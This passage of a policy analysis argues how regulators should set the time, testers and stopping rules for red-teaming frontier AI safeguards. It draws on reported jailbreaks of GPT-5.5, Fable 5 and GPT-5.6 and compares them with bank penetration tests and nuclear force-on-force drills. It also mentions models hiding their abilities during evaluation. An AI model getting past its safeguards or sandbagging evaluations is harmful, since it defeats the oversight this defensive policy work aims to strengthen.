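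Real attackers risk having their accounts banned partway through an attack, which testers usually don't. OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic from the ChatGPT agent tests through its normal enforcement process, and its staff banned the accounts of everyone who had been active. An attacker would have had to start again with a new account. OpenAI expected serious biological misuse to require weeks or months of probing, which would give its staff more time to find and ban an attacker. A law that counted only testing hours would not account for the protection that bans provide.

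Attackers also share what they find, so one success can serve them all. AISI's jailbreak took only 10 minutes because someone else had already found and published the weakness. The relevant effort is therefore the combined work of everyone who attacks the model. If 1,000 people as able as the testers each spent an hour a day attacking it, safeguards that fail once every 333 hours would fail about three times a day.

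Sharing methods within a test, by contrast, makes each extra hour less informative. Ten testers who try the same published methods mostly repeat each other's work, so a developer may learn little more from their 40 hours than from the first four. One of Anthropic's outside partners tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no help with harmful single-turn cyber requests. That is a useful check against casual misuse, but more hours on the same list would add almost nothing.

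The rate may also change for a single tester. AISI got answers to single questions from Fable 5 within hours, then spent about two more days extending the attack to longer tasks, and was still working on it when the model launched. Experts who build on partial success may become more likely to succeed over time. If so, a first day without a successful attack is weak evidence that the fifth will go the same way. OpenAI values this learning and uses many of the same private testers from one launch to the next, which makes an hour of their time more productive on the latest model than on the first.

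Finally, systems change after they are tested. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI broke them, but AISI couldn't check the final set-up because of a configuration error in the version OpenAI supplied. The six hours therefore apply to the safeguards as they were before the update. A later Claude model, Opus 5, reused Fable 5's cyber safeguards with one change, which Anthropic says concerned what users may do with source-code vulnerabilities. Hours from Fable 5 are some evidence about Opus 5, but Anthropic would have to show that neither the change nor the new model opened another route of attack.

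Retesting old attacks does not settle this. OpenAI's best automated universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 worked on 10% of a set of cyber tasks before the company added protections and on none afterwards. The protections stopped this attack, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. The automated search had used more than 700,000 GPU hours, while AISI's jailbreaks often took hours to develop. Machine time and expert time are different measures and cannot be added together.

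### A fixed floor, a rising floor or a stopping rule

A single minimum number of hours for every model would at least prevent token tests. A test that ended after five hours would have missed both AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and the 2025 jailbreak that took more than seven hours. A week of work by capable attackers is a modest requirement for a model that could help with serious crimes, and the outside tests of ChatGPT agent and Fable 5 show that developers can arrange it.

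However, a fixed number of testing hours is poor proof that safeguards are adequate. Forty hours is more than testers need to find a jailbreak that takes 10 minutes, but finding none in 40 hours is still consistent with an average of one every 13 hours. A company could also meet a minimum number of hours with unskilled testers. Counting days instead doesn't specify the amount of work, because the Code of Practice's example of 20 business days could mean one evaluator or ten.

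AISI's figures better support a minimum testing time that rises with the strength of the safeguards, because a test has to last longer than the safeguards might plausibly hold. But a developer doesn't know how strong its safeguards are until someone has attacked them. One solution is to base the minimum on the developer's own claim. Anthropic, for example, expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. If a company claimed that such experts would need 40 hours on average to break its safeguards, the 3/T rule would require 120 hours of comparable work without a successful attack to support the claim. The company could make a weaker claim and test for less time, but it would then have to justify its release with the weaker claim.

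Automated attacks could provide an early estimate of how many expert hours a model needs. Anthropic's attacking agent completed 73% of its cyber tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. A regulator could require more expert hours as this percentage falls, because easy attacks no longer reveal much. Even when the percentage is low, a company should still have experts test its model, given Li and colleagues' evidence that automated scores can mislead.

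Under this approach, a company with weak safeguards would have a shorter test only because it failed early, and it would then have to fix the problem and test again. Longer tests for companies with good safeguards are therefore less of a penalty than they seem. The larger objection is that nobody knows how many extra expert hours a given improvement in safeguards requires. AISI's comparisons show that the time can grow tenfold or more, but they do not provide a formula.

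Under a stopping rule, testers would continue until they had worked a set number of hours without finding a serious vulnerability, and each fix would restart the count. This would adjust the amount of testing to the safeguards without anyone having to estimate their strength beforehand, and it would ensure that testers spent the last hours on the version users will get. OpenAI's work with AISI partly resembles such a rule. Over four rounds in 2025, AISI reported attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them.

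Requiring a period of testing with no successful jailbreaks before release could keep some models off the market indefinitely. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round it had completed on GPT-5.6 by July 2026, and OpenAI launched the model after working to mitigate the specific attacks. One could argue that OpenAI should have waited, but the company says some jailbreaks probably exist for any model, so safeguards should make them hard to find and it should respond quickly when someone finds one. AISI also sees value in delay, because it gives defenders time to prepare before dangerous abilities become widely available. A law could therefore require developers to keep testing and report how long the final version withstood attack, while treating release as a separate decision.

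The count must also account for repeated attempts. Suppose testers find a jailbreak every 13 hours on average, and the developer's fixes never lower that rate. The system would still go 40 hours without a jailbreak about one time in 20, and the chance of this happening at least once in 14 independent attempts would be roughly even. If the developer published only the successful attempt, the 95% bound would be meaningless. The developer would have to report every round, including those that ended with a jailbreak, and a regulator could require a longer clean stretch after each failure.

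AISI has published a tool, optstop, that applies a similar idea to automated tests. It keeps running tests where the uncertainty is high and stops once the estimates are precise or stable enough. That works for a model answering repeated questions, but human attackers learn between attempts, so a stopping rule for them needs its own trials. Developers could collect some of the data for such trials by recording when each tester started, changed method and succeeded.

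Any rule based on finds has to define a find before testing starts. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required one prompt that got ChatGPT agent to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions. The private testers of GPT-5.6 only had to get prohibited answers on several examples before OpenAI examined the attack further. An attack could fail the bounty's standard but meet the other, so the same safeguards would appear to last longer under the bounty's standard. Anthropic explains that Fable 5's safeguards also block security work that is legitimate when a system's owner has authorised it, so some successful attacks may expose help that a professional could properly receive.

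One such disagreement arose soon after Fable 5's launch, when SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed an alleged jailbreak of the model. In September 2026, OpenAI was working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which could help if it distinguishes an answer to one question from reliable help with a whole attack. Until companies share such a system, a regulator could require each to set its own definition in advance.

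This evidence supports combining a stopping rule with a modest minimum number of hours more than it supports using either alone. The minimum would guard against very short tests, and the rule would lengthen the work where testers kept finding problems. But the rule would also give companies a reason to hire testers who find little. The four private organisations that attacked Astra reported no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, while OpenAI's own searches, which had privileged access, found new jailbreaks that elicited help with exploits. The criteria may have differed, so this doesn't prove that the outside testers were weak. A regulator could check a team's ability more directly by having the developer restore a known weakness in a test version and recording whether and how quickly the team finds it.

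## How finance and nuclear security regulate adversarial testing

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires the most important financial firms to have skilled testers attack their live computer systems for at least 12 weeks. In the United States, commercial nuclear plants must regularly defend themselves against mock armed assaults. Both regimes regulate how the exercise runs but let its planners target weaknesses that legislators did not foresee.

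### How a threat-led penetration test works

A threat-led penetration test (TLPT) imitates an attack on a whole firm, including its staff, by the kind of attacker likely to target it, whereas an ordinary penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in one system at a time. Article 26 of the European Union's DORA, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a TLPT at least every three years, though an authority may change the frequency for a particular firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules, which cover systemically important banks, the largest payment institutions and certain other firms, unless the authority decides that a firm's risks do not justify a test.

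DORA required the drafters of the Commission's testing rules to follow TIBER-EU, a framework for red-team tests that financial authorities were already using. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025), the euro area's central banks revised the framework in February 2025 to match the new rules. Because the framework already existed, legislators could turn a shared procedure into law, which they could not do when they wrote the EU AI Act's duty to evaluate models.

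A small control team inside the bank manages the test. The staff who defend the bank's systems, called the blue team, do not know about it, because a warning would make them unusually alert. An outside threat intelligence provider researches likely attackers, and the testers, or red team, carry out the attack. The authority assigns a test manager and at least one alternate. For the euro area's significant banks, that authority is the ECB, which adopted TIBER-EU for this purpose in November 2025, as Regulation Tomorrow reported.

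The test begins when the authority notifies the bank. Within six months, the bank submits a scope document that lists all its critical or important functions and explains why it has included or excluded each one. For each system in scope, the document describes preliminary "flags", the objectives that the testers will try to reach, such as gaining the ability to alter payment records. The bank's management body and the authority must both approve the document.

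The threat intelligence provider then spends about four weeks finding out what an attacker could learn about the bank, such as leaked passwords or software with known flaws, and who might use that information. Its report must include a scenario that threatens the availability of a service, one that threatens the integrity of data and one that threatens confidentiality. The control team's leader selects at least three of the scenarios the provider proposes, and at most one of those selected may involve a speculative future threat instead of a current one.

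Next, the testers write an attack plan, which the control team and the authority approve. It lists the attackers the testers will imitate, the routes they expect to take and any forbidden techniques. During the attack, the testers report progress at least weekly. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the later stages. The plan describes possible leg-ups, and the final report lists those the testers received. A similar record in a system card would let readers see how much of a model's result depended on experts' help.

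The testers have four weeks after the attack to report which flags they reached or missed and which routes succeeded or failed. The blue team, which by now knows about the test, has ten weeks to submit its own report and replay the attack with the testers. Once the authority accepts that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a remediation plan. For each shortcoming, the plan gives the root cause, the proposed fix, its expected completion date and the staff responsible.

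Finally, the authority attests that the test met the requirements, so that authorities in other EU countries can recognise the test. The attestation records the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack and whether the bank used its own testers. Because it does not grade the bank's security, a bank can receive it even if the testers achieved every objective they were set, which removes one reason to hire a weak team.

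A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Publishes Paper on TIBER EU* (2024) reports that the ECB suggested it would be challenging to run a test using DORA's legal technical standards alone. TIBER-EU supplies the practical guidance, and the central banks can revise it without new legislation.

### Who may attack a bank, and for how long

An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red-teaming, and at least two more testers with two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. A bank still chooses its own testers, as AI developers do, but it must first give the authority evidence of their qualifications, and it cannot hire them if the authority finds that they don't meet the requirements.

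Significant banks may use only external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but they must use external testers for every third test. A team with both employees and external testers counts as internal. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group's technology provider for the past 12 months. The experience requirements for external testers do not directly apply to internal teams, but the authority must consider them before approving a team.

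Years of experience are an imperfect measure of skill, but an authority can check them before a test begins, when it cannot yet judge the team's performance.

The 12-week minimum, like the Code of Practice's 20 business days, measures elapsed time. Three testers working 40 hours a week would put in 1,440 hours, but the regulation does not require them to work full time. Weekly reports and an approved schedule at least give the test manager a chance to notice an idle team. The bank, the testers, the intelligence provider and the test managers must also agree on when the attack ends, so the bank cannot end it alone after 12 weeks.

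### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) itself defines the attacker that a nuclear plant must be able to repel. Its "design basis threat", described in the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, sets out the adversary's characteristics, equipment and tactics. A 2007 revision added the ability to attack in several teams and from multiple entry points, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

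The NRC has run "force-on-force" inspections since 1991, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, and Congress made them mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The law, as quoted in the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), requires the Commission to conduct a security evaluation at least once every three years. The evaluation must include exercises that simulate the design basis threat as far as practicable, and the Commission must mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the result.

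In 2025, an inspection had two phases. NRC inspectors first toured the site, studied its defences and tried out attacks in tabletop drills on a mock-up. They then wrote scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with advice from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. In the second phase, a mock adversary force tried to reach a "target set" and simulate destroying it. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably seriously damage the reactor core or expose spent fuel. One guard force took part in the exercise while another protected the plant.

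The mock attackers may have a conflict of interest, depending on who employs them. In 2013 the nuclear industry contracted them to NRC specifications (NRC, 2013), whereas the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) describes the mock adversary forces as provided by the agency. Special forces personnel also independently evaluate the attackers' performance, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*. This helps to show whether a plant held out because its guards were good or because the attack was poor.

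The NRC rates each exercise as effective, marginal or ineffective, or as indeterminate if an anomaly makes the outcome impossible to judge. Each year it sends Congress a public report with the number of exercises in each category and a non-public report with the details, so outsiders can follow the overall results without learning how to attack a particular plant.

The table compares the EU rules with the American programme as it stood in 2025.

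| Element | EU finance: fixed | EU finance: left to judgement | US nuclear: fixed | US nuclear: left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | At least three scenarios, based mainly on current threats | Which attackers to imitate and how they attack | Design basis threat | Attack scenarios for each site |
| People | Minimum experience and team size for external testers | Skill of internal testers, exceptions for scarce experts | Attackers who meet NRC standards, special forces advisers | Make-up of each inspection team |
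| Time | Test at least every three years, attack of at least 12 weeks | Hours worked, any time beyond 12 weeks | Inspection at least every three years, with two exercises | Length of each assault |
| Report | Contents and deadlines, including a remediation plan | Seriousness of findings, order of fixes | Outcome category, annual report to Congress | Whether an anomaly spoiled the result |
| Supervisor | Authority approves scope, threat report and attack plan | Whether each document allows an effective test | NRC plans, runs and rates the exercise | How to probe a site's weaknesses |

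The two regimes set their minimum requirements at different legal levels. In the EU, binding regulations set minimums for the length of the attack and the testers' experience. The American statute sets the three-year cycle and the link to the design basis threat, but the NRC decides how many exercises to hold and who runs them. It changed both by its own decisions in 2024 and 2026.

### Did the minimums improve testing?

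There is little evidence for the testing rules in finance. The recitals to the Commission's regulation cite experience with TIBER-EU as the reason for requiring at least 12 weeks and two test managers, but they give no figures. Testers plausibly need weeks to enter a bank and move through its systems unnoticed, but it is unknown whether they find much more in 12 weeks than in eight. Authorities could investigate this by recording when testers reach each flag.

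The nuclear programme has published results. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 (47%) failed to stop the mock attackers. In 2025, the NRC rated 30 of 33 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective. It recorded only eight ineffective exercises between 2018 and 2025.

Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC. He agrees that plants' performance has improved significantly but estimates that 5% to 10% still fail each year. The NRC's figures show no ineffective exercises in 2020 or 2024, so his estimate cannot be right for every year unless he also counts other poor results.

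The two failure rates are not strictly comparable, because the earlier figures count plants, the later ones count exercises, and the rules changed in between. The NRC also tightened its security requirements after the attacks of September 2001, including by assuming a larger attacking force, so it is less likely that failures fell just because the test got easier. Mandatory exercises probably helped, but the figures cannot separate their effect from that of the new requirements. The figures are also better evidence about the plants' defences than about the quality of the tests.

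EHS Today reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found several weaknesses in the NRC's earlier exercises. Plants used more defenders than on a normal day, the attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and they carried rubber guns that could not simulate gunfire. The later programme uses electronic equipment to simulate weapons and special forces advisers to help plan the attacks. A three-year cycle alone would not have produced these improvements, because a poor exercise can still meet the schedule.

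### Rehearsed defences, cost and scarce testers

Nuclear plant operators know the date of the exercise in advance. The NRC defends this on grounds of safety and logistics, because a plant needs time to staff two separate guard forces. Advance notice makes sense when armed guards might mistake a mock attack for a real one. But guards who fail after months of preparation would probably also fail on an ordinary night, while success is much weaker evidence of how they would do without notice. Banks can keep their tests secret because a mistaken alarm is easier to contain, although the control team still has to watch for detection and stop the response from escalating.

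A test built around a defined adversary can also miss the attack that eventually comes. Lyman writes that before September 2001 the main concerns were vehicle bombs and ground assaults, not hijacked aircraft, and that the NRC never required plants to defend against attacks from the air. He concedes that no practical measures would protect a plant against a hijacked jet. The EU's speculative scenario is a modest way to look beyond known threats, but a bank does not have to include one.

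DORA limits the cost of testing by requiring only a small share of financial firms to do it. A firm that operates in several EU countries can carry out one test under a single set of rules, and firms that share a technology supplier can sometimes test together. These arrangements reduce duplication, but they are not evidence that a 12-week attack is worth the money.

The Commission anticipated a shortage of qualified testers. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire testers who do not meet the experience requirements if it takes measures to offset the risk and records them. The exception is sensible, though banks could overuse it if authorities rarely object. The attestation seems meant to disclose when a bank has relied on it, but the annex refers to a paragraph of Article 5 that does not exist. This looks like a small drafting error, but it matters because disclosure is the main protection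 against routine use of the exception.

In the United States, the argument over cost has led the NRC to give up running the exercises. In February 2026 its staff proposed changes that, combined with others already under way, would cut direct hours for routine security inspections by about half. The staff still wanted the NRC to run two exercises at each plant, because a single exercise might end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. In April the commissioners kept to one NRC-run exercise per inspection and gave plants a bigger role in writing scenarios. After the current three-year cycle, which ends in 2028, the NRC will observe one exercise run by the plant. *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) described this as a phase-out of NRC-led drills.

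The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* argues that the changes preserve the goals of inspection with about half the resources. The commissioners also told staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines. Lyman replies that plants will be able to arrange exercises they can win, and in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, he compares these exercises to professional wrestling.

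Lyman has the better argument about incentives. Under the NRC's procedure, an ineffective exercise is a performance deficiency for the plant, so a plant that designs its own attack has a reason to choose one it can defeat. The commissioners' decision to present outcomes as learning opportunities may weaken that incentive. But the decline that is supposed to trigger more oversight would be harder to detect, because results from self-run exercises will not be comparable with earlier ones.

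Lyman also calls the change legally dubious. The statute requires the NRC to "conduct security evaluations" that include exercises, and the NRC could argue that observing and judging an exercise meets this requirement. The statute also requires the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest, which makes that argument harder to defend, but it lets the NRC decide which measures are necessary. If legislators want the regulator to control the attack, they should write that into the statute.

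### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A bank can list its critical functions before a test, and a nuclear plant's operator knows which equipment keeps the reactor core safe. The developer of a new AI model has no equivalent list of the model's dangerous abilities, because capability red-teaming is partly an attempt to discover them. The developer can set a flag for an ability it already suspects, such as breaking into a hardened browser, but if it agreed on all the flags in advance, its experts might overlook a dangerous ability nobody had thought to include.

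Red teams at banks and nuclear plants also test something different. They test the defences, whereas capability red-teaming tests how much a model would add to an attack. A strong team's failure to break into a bank is evidence of good security, but biologists may get little useful help from a model because they failed to elicit what it can do. Setting a minimum level of experience for testers makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

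Safeguard red-teaming is much closer to a bank test. The developer knows which filters it has installed and which answers it wants to prevent, so it can define beforehand what counts as a successful attack. The perimeter is still harder to define, because an attacker can phrase the same request in countless ways. Attackers can also share a jailbreak, whereas a gap in one nuclear plant's fence does not let anyone into another plant.

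Threat intelligence is also harder to obtain for an unreleased AI model than for a bank. A bank's threat intelligence provider can study criminals who have attacked other banks and search for stolen passwords, but nobody outside the developer and its testers has had a chance to misuse the model. The threat model for an unreleased system therefore has to rely more on older models and expert judgement.

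DORA's timetables would not suit frontier models either. A bank that used each deadline in full, spent four weeks on threat intelligence and ran the shortest permitted attack would need about 60 weeks to complete a test, not counting the authority's reviews. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within six months in 2026. DORA's process can be slow because it tests systems already in use, which the bank can repair afterwards. Much of the value of testing a frontier model comes from finding dangers before release.

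## What AI laws, codes and standards already require of red teams

The closest AI counterpart to DORA's testing rules is Appendix 3 of the EU's Code of Practice, by Samwald and colleagues. It describes the evaluations that signatories commit to running at least once before they put a model with systemic risk on the market. Appendix 3 covers model evaluations in general, rather than prescribing one type of exercise as DORA does, so it applies to expert red-teaming only when a provider uses that method. But the Code does require open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and for the limits of a model's abilities, and a fixed set of questions cannot provide such testing. OpenAI relied mainly on fixed tests to assess GPT-6 Astra's biological abilities, so to meet this requirement it would have to point to its red-teaming or other exploratory work.

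The Code commits signatories to whatever it says they "will" do. Where it calls something indicative or introduces it with "for example", they may meet the commitment in another way. Signing is voluntary, and only the AI Act itself binds companies that don't sign.

### Rigour and elicitation

The Code's signatories commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its results are as accurate as science allows in the test setting. The Code's suggestions for showing this include using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions, and blinding raters or reporting how much they agreed. Anthropic's crop-disease exercises, which had five or six teams and no group working without the model, would do badly if judged by these suggestions. Anthropic could reply that the suggestions are only examples and that it weighed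 the exercises alongside other evidence, but it would then need another way to show that the results were accurate.

External validity means that the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A provider can support this by documenting how the test differed from real conditions, for example if a panel tested an earlier version of the model.

The Code requires testers to elicit at least as much from the model as the relevant misuse actors could. The model must have tools similar to those it will have in use, and providers must use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that it hides its abilities during the test.

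How high that floor is depends on the attackers in the provider's own risk scenarios, and the Code requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios in "appropriate" detail. The Code is much more exact about people who might steal a model. It describes one category, non-state attackers from outside the company, as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It has no similar definition of the attackers red-teamers should imitate. If a provider used the definition for model theft to test its cyber safeguards, and took "several months" to mean three, ten people working 40 hours a week would put in about 5,200 hours. Participants in Anthropic's public bounty on safeguards like Fable 5's put in about 1,000 hours.

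The Code requires companies to test safeguards more broadly and deeply the more a release depends on them, and to include adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. A company that would consider its model acceptable without any filters can therefore test the filters lightly. OpenAI could not have justified light testing of Astra's cyber safeguards this way after it classified the model as Critical. The Code does not specify a number of hours or attempts for these tests.

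### Testers, time and access

Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the hazard. Any one of the Code's indicative qualifications is enough: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk; having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in a directly relevant field.

That bar may not exclude generalists. Anthropic treated three PhD microbiologists as generalists in its first crop-disease exercise, yet each could probably count as qualified if a doctorate in general microbiology is "relevant to the systemic risk". The list of qualifications does not include experience of attacking models, and the Code requires "adequate staffing" without setting a minimum team size. DORA sets minimums for both experience and team size in external teams.

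Teams must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse an evaluation competently. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. A provider that allowed ten days would not automatically break its commitment, but it ought to be able to explain why ten were enough. Because the 20 days include preparation and analysis, a panel could spend 15 of them writing tasks and scoring answers and only five testing the model. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how long specialists should probe a model.

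The Code's rule on access is ambiguous. Teams must receive adequate access, "including, as appropriate," technical details such as the model's internal activations and written reasoning, "and access to" the version with the fewest safeguards. A provider could argue that "as appropriate" applies to the whole list and give its experts only the protected model. The stricter reading, under which experts must also get the version with the fewest safeguards, is more convincing for capability tests. The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a required minimum, and experts cannot measure what a model can do if it keeps refusing their requests. On either reading, a provider does not have to build a helpful-only version if none exists.

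### Outside evaluators

Signatories also commit to having qualified outsiders, as well as their own staff, evaluate the model. These outsiders need significant knowledge of the hazard, experience testing models and suitable information security. They must be independent of the provider in finances, operations and management.

The Code does not specify whether a testing fee counts as financial dependence. Losing one red-teaming contract would have little effect on a consultancy the size of Deloitte, but it might put a small laboratory out of business if the laboratory earned most of its income from two or three developers. The AI Office could reasonably treat the two differently.

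A provider may go without outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an acceptable reference model. The reference model must have completed a full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published, and the provider must know it well and have no other reason to doubt its safety. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario and score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. This exception suits smaller or cheaper versions of existing models better than new flagships, which usually score higher. Because it relies on benchmarks, the exception could remove the outside expert most likely to notice if a model became more dangerous in a way that didn't affect its scores.

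The requirement also does not apply if a provider searches early but fails to appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it does not have to delay the release. Some exception is realistic because qualified testers are scarce. But unless the AI Office examines the search itself, a provider could avoid the requirement by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

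After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. They normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. Outside experts may therefore find problems that a pre-release panel missed, but only after the public has access to the model.

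### What the AI Office should receive

Much of what Anthropic and OpenAI leave out of their system cards should reach the AI Office. Before launch, signatories have to complete a Model Report with all the evaluation results that bear on the risk. They must explain how they ran and scored each test, how they brought out the model's abilities, and what access, time, staffing and other resources the testers had. The AI Office ought therefore to be able to learn how long Anthropic's biologists worked, which is not public.

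The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If one conversation in 200 alarmed an expert, five random samples would have a 2.5% chance of including it. The Code partly deals with this by requiring providers to add any record that materially affects understanding of the risk, and to supply more samples if the AI Office asks.

Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers and explain how they will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. This partly addresses Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic lacks a decision rule. But if a tier depends on whether a model can replace a leading specialist, the company still needs a rule for turning a panel's ratings into a yes or no, and Appendix 3 does not include one.

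### Signing and enforcement

The European Commission says that companies that sign and follow the Code have less administrative work and more legal certainty than those that show compliance in other ways. However, according to the Code's objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that has not signed the Code may reject the 20-day example and the list of qualifications, but must then persuade the AI Office that its own arrangements satisfy the Act.

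The Commission's list of signatories in August 2026 did not include Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, so it is not proof that every leading developer accepts Appendix 3. These companies may still test their models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes Meta among twelve companies with published safety policies in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

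The Commission gained the power to enforce Article 55 on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Red-teamers could use the channel to report that a company had cut an exercise short or left out an awkward finding.

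The public warnings sharpened after incidents involving OpenAI's agents. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told journalists that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

None of these steps settles how good a red-team exercise has to be. This may have to be decided in individual cases, and the AI Office has few people to handle them. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Assigning test managers to every major model release, as DORA's authorities do for each bank's test, would occupy much of that unit.

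### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how they use third parties in those assessments. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The Act sets no qualifications for testers, no minimum testing time and no rule about which version of the model testers receive.

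Disclosure still has legal consequences. A developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A company that promised a month of testing by ten virologists would have to provide it, while a promise of only "expert red-teaming" would commit it to very little. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

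*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identifies how much detail these frameworks should contain as an open choice. The report supports the general approach of SB 53. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, and premature rules could entrench ineffective policies. The law therefore lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence and empowers public bodies to check their claims.

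This argument has some force for red-teaming, since nobody yet knows how many experts or hours a panel needs. Checking the panel's work is the harder part. Ziosi and co-authors accept that California will have to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, and the state could hardly verify a biological panel's work from a published summary.

SB 53 could raise the quality of testing indirectly, because it requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If a standards body published a sound protocol for expert red-teaming, companies would have to address it publicly, though they could still say they had adopted only parts of it.

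New York's legislature at first went further. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. This would have set a standard for the quality of the tests as well as the records, because an exercise without written instructions or scoring rules would have failed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, relies mainly on published frameworks and reports, as SB 53 does. According to Carnegie's report, SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in both New York and Illinois.

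### The federal government's voluntary measures

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, concerns the government's own assessment of AI models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The government may then ask participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure operators, receive it. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes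 AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*.

Critics have focused on secrecy and the lack of outside checks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It also objects that there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump, on behalf of a coalition of advocates, to release the testing framework.

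It makes sense to keep the benchmark's tasks secret, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. Secrecy about the testers' qualifications is harder to justify. The public information about the process concerns a benchmark for cyber abilities, so it sets no visible standard for expert red-teaming and does not cover biology.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. It contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. None of these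 commitments, as listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), mentions red-teaming.

The "minimum internal standards" are controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A reader could easily mistake them for a minimum standard of testing. The controls mainly address what a model might do unprompted, whereas expert red teams in biology and cybersecurity also have to examine how people could misuse it.

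A good external auditor would probably ask for red-teaming records anyway, but the published commitments don't specify what qualifications or access the auditor must have, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The accord includes Meta, which has not signed the EU's Code, so it could bring some outside scrutiny to that company.

### Standards in preparation

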